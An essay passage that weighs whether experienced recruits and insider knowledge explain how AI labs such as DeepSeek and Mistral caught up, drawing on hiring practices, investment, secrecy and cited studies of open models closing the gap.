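DeepSeek seems to have deliberately avoided experienced recruits. A headhunter quoted by KrASIA said the company usually hired people with no more than three to five years of experience and often rejected those with more than eight. Three core contributors to the paper that introduced GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, did the research as doctoral interns. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive, as saying that people returning from overseas had not produced V2.

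Some of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals did hire veterans. StepFun hired from Microsoft Research Asia, and 01.AI's founding team came from Microsoft, Google Brain and ByteDance. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, DeepSeek released the first open model to catch up with GPT-4. These companies had different budgets and aims, so this is weak evidence that veterans don't help, but it shows that a company could succeed without them.

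### Money, reputation and secrecy

A well-known founder may save a group months by attracting investment and outside help, even without knowing any secrets. Lightspeed, Index Ventures and Redpoint invested in Mistral before it had a model to show, probably largely because of its founders' records. Jiang and colleagues thank CoreWeave for round-the-clock help with their cluster, and two developers of widely used training software for adding Mistral's changes on a tight schedule. By contrast, the students behind OpenGPT-2 could not get OpenAI's researchers to answer their questions.

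Causation can also run the other way, because good researchers prefer to join groups that already have chips and strong colleagues. In his memo, Zuckerberg promised much more computing power than smaller laboratories could offer. A group with those resources might have built a good model without the recruits, who would then get credit for it.

Secrecy makes it hard to correct for either problem. Researchers don't cite what a colleague remembered from a previous job, and disclosing it might invite a lawsuit. Public accounts therefore mention "experience" without describing it.

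Experienced people probably help a group avoid mistakes and get a better model for its money, and Mistral and Meta are the best examples. There is much less evidence that insiders brought secrets about a particular model, or that a group needs insiders to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview but only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from the following year. They credit reverse engineering and distillation, and don't mention hiring. They chose the models and tests themselves, so the speed-up is less certain than the fact that rivals caught up.

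Skill still mattered in DeepSeek's success, since 31 people worked on all five of its main papers and could learn from each model before starting the next. They had trained a 67-billion-parameter model and V2 before they attempted V3. Mistral's founders had gained similar practice at DeepMind and Meta, at those companies' expense.
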